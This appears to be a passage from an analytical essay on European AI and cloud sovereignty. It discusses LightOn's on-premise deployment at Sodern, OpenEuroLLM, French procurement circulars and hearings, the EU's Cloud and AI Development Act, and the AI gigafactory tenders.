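Sodern, a subsidiary of the rocket maker ArianeGroup, makes star trackers, devices that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It also supplies the French armed forces and contributes to the country's nuclear deterrent. LightOn (2025) announced in June that Sodern had installed Paradigm for its more than 450 employees on its own servers, which Dell built with Nvidia hardware. The employees use Paradigm to write and document code, search technical and administrative databases, draft texts and summarise documents.

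LightOn reported faster workflows and time savings under the heading "Measurable Productivity Gains", but gave no measurements. ActuIA repeated these gains as Sodern's own claims, also without figures. Neither named the model that Sodern runs, so readers can't compare it with the strongest models.

That may have been the wrong comparison for Sodern. According to LightOn, Sodern had initially restricted public AI tools over data security concerns, and its deputy general manager, Jean-Marc Espinasse, called running the system on its own infrastructure "non-negotiable". Such a company is choosing between a weaker model and very little AI, so Daudet's case for on-premise deployment is much stronger there than for a business that could safely use a hosted service.

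## What does he want France and the EU to fund and buy?

Sodern could buy its own servers, but a European cloud or a family of European models also needs government support. Daudet has given governments much less detail than he has given companies. His proposals for governments consist of one sentence in 2022 and two short statements in February 2025.

In *Cloud souverain*, Daudet wrote that Europe needed a truly sovereign cloud, "accompanied by a Buy European Act". He didn't suggest a sum or a quota, or explain which buyers the law should bind or what would make a supplier European. He also praised the publicly funded BLOOM model and observed that private companies did almost all the work on LLMs, but he didn't ask the state to pay for a successor.

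The missing details affect how much extra a ministry would pay to buy European. The name recalls the Buy American Act of 1933, under which US federal agencies add a percentage to the price of foreign goods when they compare bids. If 20% were added to foreign bids, a ministry would choose a European service at €115,000 over an American one at €100,000, but not a European one at €125,000. A law that excluded foreign suppliers would make the ministry buy the European service at either price.

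Supporters of such laws expect guaranteed demand to lead to investment. A cloud provider that knows hospitals will buy from it for ten years can borrow money for servers and developers. Its products improve, private customers follow, and eventually it can compete without help. But a supplier with guaranteed customers may decide it has no need to improve.

In a press release about joining OpenEuroLLM (LightOn, 2025), Daudet said that Europe had the talent and resources to lead in AI, and that it should make use of the AI Act and "support a coordinated approach from its leaders". He also backed open-source models as a way to achieve digital sovereignty, but again named no budget. Companies often polish the quotes in their press releases, so the essay he signed is better evidence of what he thinks.

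### The AI Act as a "catalyst"

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans a few uses, sets requirements for risky ones such as screening job applicants, and obliges developers of general-purpose models to document them. Daudet called it "a true catalyst for innovation towards trustworthy AI" on 3 February 2025. This was a prediction, since the first bans had taken effect only the day before.

Many European executives saw the Act differently. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, signed an open letter asking the European Commission to delay the Act's main obligations by two years. In *European Startups and Generative AI*, a study for the French think tank IFRI, Le Picard (2025) also lists the cost of complying with regulation as one reason productivity at European technology companies has stagnated.

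The disagreement may come partly from what each company sells. LightOn's customers pay for control over who sees which data, and stricter rules give them more reason to buy it. Mistral makes large general-purpose models and has to meet the Act's requirements for them.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM aims to build open-source models in many European languages for businesses and public services. The project started on 1 February 2025 and runs for three years. Its 20 partners, from nine countries, are six companies and applied research bodies, nine universities and other research organisations, and five supercomputing centres. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project.

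OpenEuroLLM has a budget of €37.4 million, and the EU's Digital Europe Programme pays €20.6 million of it. Le Picard puts the cost of a single cutting-edge model at around $100 million in late 2024, and cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive of $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 or 2026. The project therefore doesn't have enough money to compete with the largest American models. It does have enough to make something useful, since DeepSeek reported spending just under $6 million on the final training phase of one strong model.

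Daudet said in the same release that relevance and accessibility mattered more than raw performance. By that standard, OpenEuroLLM will succeed if companies and public services choose its models over the free Chinese and American ones that many of them already use.

His hope for coordination has fared less well. Mistral, Europe's best-known model maker, is not a partner in OpenEuroLLM, and the French state is building its own shared AI system with Mistral and the cloud provider Outscale. Le Picard thinks spending on a race for sovereign models would mainly benefit Nvidia, and would rather Europe adopted Mistral as its champion. OpenEuroLLM is not purely European either, since one of its partners, Silo AI, belongs to the American chipmaker AMD.

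### What the French state buys

France has no Buy European Act, but on 5 February 2026 the prime minister sent ministries a circular on buying digital technology. Stéphanie Schaer, who heads the state's digital directorate (Dinum), explained it at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026). The circular defines sovereignty as a nation's ability to act autonomously in strategic areas by controlling its dependence on non-European suppliers, from hardware to hosting. Ministries must choose tools by three criteria: how well they do the job, digital sovereignty and security. They should look for existing products before building new ones. Schaer mentioned no quota or price advantage for European bidders.

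The state spends €4.2 billion a year on digital technology. Dinum reviews new projects above €15 million and will now also review hosted software subscriptions above €2 million a year. Classified systems are exempt, so some of the most sensitive purchases are outside Dinum's control. When Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chair, asked about reports that the finance ministry had approached the American data company Palantir over its financial intelligence unit, Schaer said she could not comment.

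Schaer said that seven providers held the SecNumCloud qualification and that 99% of the state's cloud orders already went to European companies, nearly all of them French. The 99% figure is well above the 70% that Richard reported for sovereign solutions, perhaps because the two use different definitions.

Public bodies as a whole buy more from abroad. Ugap, a state purchasing body with 22,000 public customers, makes about 70% of its cloud sales and 55.5% of its software sales with suppliers it considers sovereign, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 23* (2026). Its president, Edward Jossa, said that sales of non-sovereign software were still growing steadily. Fermigier (2026), who argues in *Logiciel libre* for binding rules in favour of free software, estimates that French public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe, including at least €1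 billion on products that already have a free-software equivalent.

French suppliers liked the circular but want it to lead to orders. The trade body Numeum asked that the circular's principles "actually change purchasing practices". In September 2026, two ministers signed a pact with the industry to speed up the use of sovereign products in government (numerique.gouv.fr, *Pacte Numérique et IA*). Hexatrust, a group of French security and cloud companies, also signed, and its president said that only results counted (Ducellier, 2026, *Pacte numérique et IA*).

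### What the EU plans to buy

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of measures on technological sovereignty. Its announcement, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), lists two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI, along with an open-source strategy and a plan for AI in energy. The sums include €200 billion for data centres by 2036, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that most of them are targets for money the Commission hopes to attract.

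The draft law on cloud and AI is the part closest to Daudet's 2022 proposal. Member states would assess the risks of depending on foreign suppliers, and public buyers would use a common purchasing framework, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels of assurance. The lowest only requires infrastructure in the EU, which an American company can provide. The second requires proof of independence from non-EU countries, the third requires European ownership and control, and the fourth extends control to the whole supply chain. How much the law would resemble a Buy European Act depends on how many contracts governments place at the third level or above. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the draft.

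Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's French vice-president, is working on a regulation that would favour European suppliers in all public purchasing in response to Donald Trump's tariffs, according to La Lettre's *Stéphane Séjourné intègre la simplification dans la réforme des marchés publics* (2026).

The EU is also promising to buy computing power. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC, the EU body responsible for supercomputers, invited companies to build up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI. Public money would pay for computing time, which makes governments an "anchor customer" and reduces the risk for private investors, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. This is the theory behind European preference applied to GPUs. The preliminary figures in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026)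 were:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum GPUs at opening (H100 equivalent) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum GPUs after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion (estimate) | €400 million | €800 million |

The EU would fund seven sites, with €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. If national governments match this, public funding would reach €10 billion, the figure the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) gives. However, Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that only the EU's first €1 billion is secure. The rest depends on an EU budget that member states have yet to agree on.

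Each project needs a lead company that Europeans own and control, and its data must stay under EU jurisdiction. The June conditions were looser on hardware. Bidders were to consider European chips where these are competitive. The conditions also allowed foreign hyperscalers to rent capacity and run it themselves. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC in March to reject any consortium that foreign hyperscalers dominate. The ownership rule for the lead company partly meets this request, but a site could still depend on an American customer for much of its income.

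Even the smallest site would open with about 25 times as many GPUs as Scaleway bought in 2023, far more than Daudet asked for, but the sites will come late. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 because governments needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and give them 18 months to start operating, so the first sites would open in the second half of 2028, six years after Daudet's essay.

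### Would public buyers pay more for worse tools?

They would often pay more at first. A French bill would extend the protection of sensitive data in the cloud to local authorities, with an exemption where the extra cost is "significant". Green members of parliament called this too vague and proposed a threshold of 35% in *Amendement n° CL11* (Belluco, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026), but the amendment lapsed. SecNumCloud offers carry a premium of 25% to 40%, so a 35% threshold would have exempted only the most expensive ones, while the bill's wording could exempt nearly all of them.

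At the public buyers' hearing, Jossa said that the weights of a contract's criteria can't add up to more than 100%, so any weight for sovereignty has to come from price, quality, or social and environmental goals. He also said that moving off a major piece of software takes a large IT department at least a year and delays other projects. Lionel Schweitzer, of the local authorities' purchasing body Canut, said that staff were close to "digital burn-out" when they lost the office software they had grown up with.

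Staying with American suppliers can be expensive too. Thomas Jan of UniHa, which buys for French hospitals, told the Assemblée nationale that one university hospital had received a VMware offer 800% higher for the same needs. That was an extreme case, but he said Microsoft's prices normally rise by 20% when contracts are renewed every four years. He also said that running two competing systems side by side used to cost more than relying on one, but was now cheaper.

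UniHa's IT purchasing arm is also testing whether public demand can create a better product. It has put together about €2 million, partly from twelve hospitals and other health institutions, to turn existing open-source programs into an office suite that works with hospital systems. At the April hearing, Jan expected a product by the end of 2026. Even hospitals that keep using Microsoft could benefit, because a credible alternative would help them negotiate.

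### Trade rules and protected companies

The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, noted at the same hearing that EU procurement law forbids public buyers from favouring "sovereign" offers, though they can ask for open-source software. A new EU law could change this. But the EU and the United States have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which requires them to open many public contracts to each other's companies. Its national security exception would protect a rule about defence or intelligence data better than a general preference for European office software, especially one that the Commission presents as a response to tariffs.

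A preference could also protect companies that don't need or deserve it. Bidders for a gigafactory must show an average turnover above €200 million and experience of running large AI data centres, so a company of LightOn's size could only take part in a consortium. LightOn, and Daudet as a shareholder, could gain more from a preference for European software than from the gigafactories.

Deciding which suppliers are European is also a problem. Ugap looks at where a supplier and its parent company have their headquarters, and relies on what suppliers declare. On this basis it counts Bleu and S3NS as sovereign, although they resell American software. Jossa admitted that the risk of a foreign "kill switch" was not fully resolved. A Buy European Act with the same definition could send public money to the partnerships that Reynaud criticised.

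### American technology and European law

Le Picard thinks Europe is wrong to pursue total technological independence, which he calls an illusion. He wants European companies to use American platforms in the short term, while competition among those platforms keeps prices low. He believes most of the economic value lies in tools for developers and in products for industries Europe knows well, such as aerospace and healthcare, so Europe should focus on those. He co-founded an image-generation start-up, so he knows how much young companies rely on free credits from American clouds, though he also has an interest in keeping those credits.

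Daudet would probably accept much of this, since LightOn also adapts existing models to particular businesses. He and Le Picard disagree about what happens when the period of low prices ends. Le Picard acknowledges that the credits are designed to create long-term dependence, and the public buyers described what suppliers can charge once customers depend on them. Le Picard's plan also assumes that the United States will let American companies keep selling abroad, but in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its newest models. Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, had argued in CEPA's online journal in February 2025 that the United States should offer its allies technology and joint investment.

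In *La souveraineté, c’est par le droit, pas par la nationalité des entreprises*, Le Noan (2026) objects to the focus on ownership. He argues that economic strength produces sovereignty, and that a state should ask whether companies on its territory obey its laws, protect citizens' data and secure critical infrastructure. A company's nationality does not determine whether it does these things.

This is a good argument against a blanket preference, but it is weaker when two countries' laws conflict. Latombe told the public buyers about Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. Some American companies had refused to serve Guillou, which Latombe said had made the judge's life hell. French law had not kept his services running, even though he had not broken it.
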